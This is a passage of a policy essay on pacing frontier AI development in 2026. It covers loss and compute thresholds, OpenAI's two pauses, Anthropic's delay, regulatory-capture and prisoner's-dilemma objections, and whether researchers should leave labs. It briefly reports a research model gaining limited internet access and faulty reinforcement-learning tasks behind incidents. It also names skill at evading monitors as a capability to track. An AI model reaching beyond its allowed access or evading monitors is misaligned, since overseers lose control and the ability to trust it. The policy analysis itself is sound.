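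He also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Even honest companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code, which its competitors presumably cannot use.

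Companies can also reach a fixed limit sooner than expected. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Suppose companies had agreed to stop when the loss had fallen by another 0.1. They would have had about four and a half years to prepare their safeguards at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

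The amount of computation used in training is easier to know in advance, but it is a poor guide to ability. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied only above that figure would have missed them.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a company can measure the first two only once it has a model, so they suit decisions about internal use better than decisions about whether to begin training. For the latter, a regulator could combine a forecast of the loss with results from the company's previous model, and require a new review partway through training if the forecast proved wrong.

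### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI showed twice in 2026 that a leading developer can pause its work. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. The Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, also from August, describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

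These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give up a model. Both followed security failures or warnings, lasted about two weeks or less, and ended when OpenAI chose to resume. The August pause also did not keep Astra from the public for long. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the model was released in early September, and quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

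Stopping for two weeks may also cost a company less than it seems, because it can keep selling its existing models and may be able to use the idle chips to serve customers. A harder test would be a six-month pause while a competitor released something better, and neither episode was close to that. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

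Anthropic's delay is slightly better evidence, since no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic already had an unreleased model stronger than anything it sold, which must have made waiting easier. Its share price also rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have objected.

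### Objections to pacing

Some opponents distrust the people making the proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*. He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic could afford audits and evaluators that might burden a new competitor. Amodei also wants stricter controls on Chinese access to chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the output of another company's model.

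But the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. And a rule can protect the public even if it benefits the company that suggested it. Legislators could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by choosing testers who do not depend on the largest companies for work, and by checking whether the thresholds cover small firms whose models pose little danger.

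Slowing down has a cost in lost benefits too. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die during any delay who might otherwise have lived. Supporters of pacing have to argue that the time would reduce the chance of something worse. A delay of *d* years is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *L* > *d* × *B*

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *B* is the benefit that each year of delay gives up. If a catastrophe would cost 200 times as much as a year of delay, one year is worthwhile when it lowers the probability by more than half a percentage point. Nobody has a reliable figure for any of these quantities, which helps explain why informed people disagree so much.

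Amodei's main reason for rejecting a complete halt is that others would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to wait will fail unless breaking it brings a penalty. If each company would prefer to wait as long as its rivals also waited, outside evaluators who could confirm that everyone was waiting might be enough to sustain a pause. A law with penalties would work in both situations, which matters because companies in either one have reason to say they want everyone to slow down, so their public statements don't show which one they are in.

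American law cannot bind China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 analysis *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best public models. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. That could use up most of a three-month lead if all research stopped, but researchers could continue with older models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may still be good. This seems sensible for short delays, which would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. A long pause by one country would be much harder to defend without an agreement that others could verify.

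### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues that some of the people building these models should stop. Few people can run a frontier training project, so those who leave would be hard to replace. Many departures could slow a company down and might also change opinion outside it. Siddiqui lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious approach.

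Amodei argues that a responsible company that builds AI carefully can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field. But employees can notice dangers that outsiders would miss, and over a thousand of them signed the July letter.

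Whether to leave depends partly on the job. Someone whose work mainly makes models more capable has a stronger reason to leave than someone who tests whether a model is safe, since a careless replacement for the tester could do more harm. Some may be able to change jobs within the same company. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more. Anyone who stays for the sake of safety should decide in advance what would make them go, such as the company overruling its own limits. They also have a reason not to wait too long, because a company will have less need for people who might refuse as AI becomes able to do more of the research.
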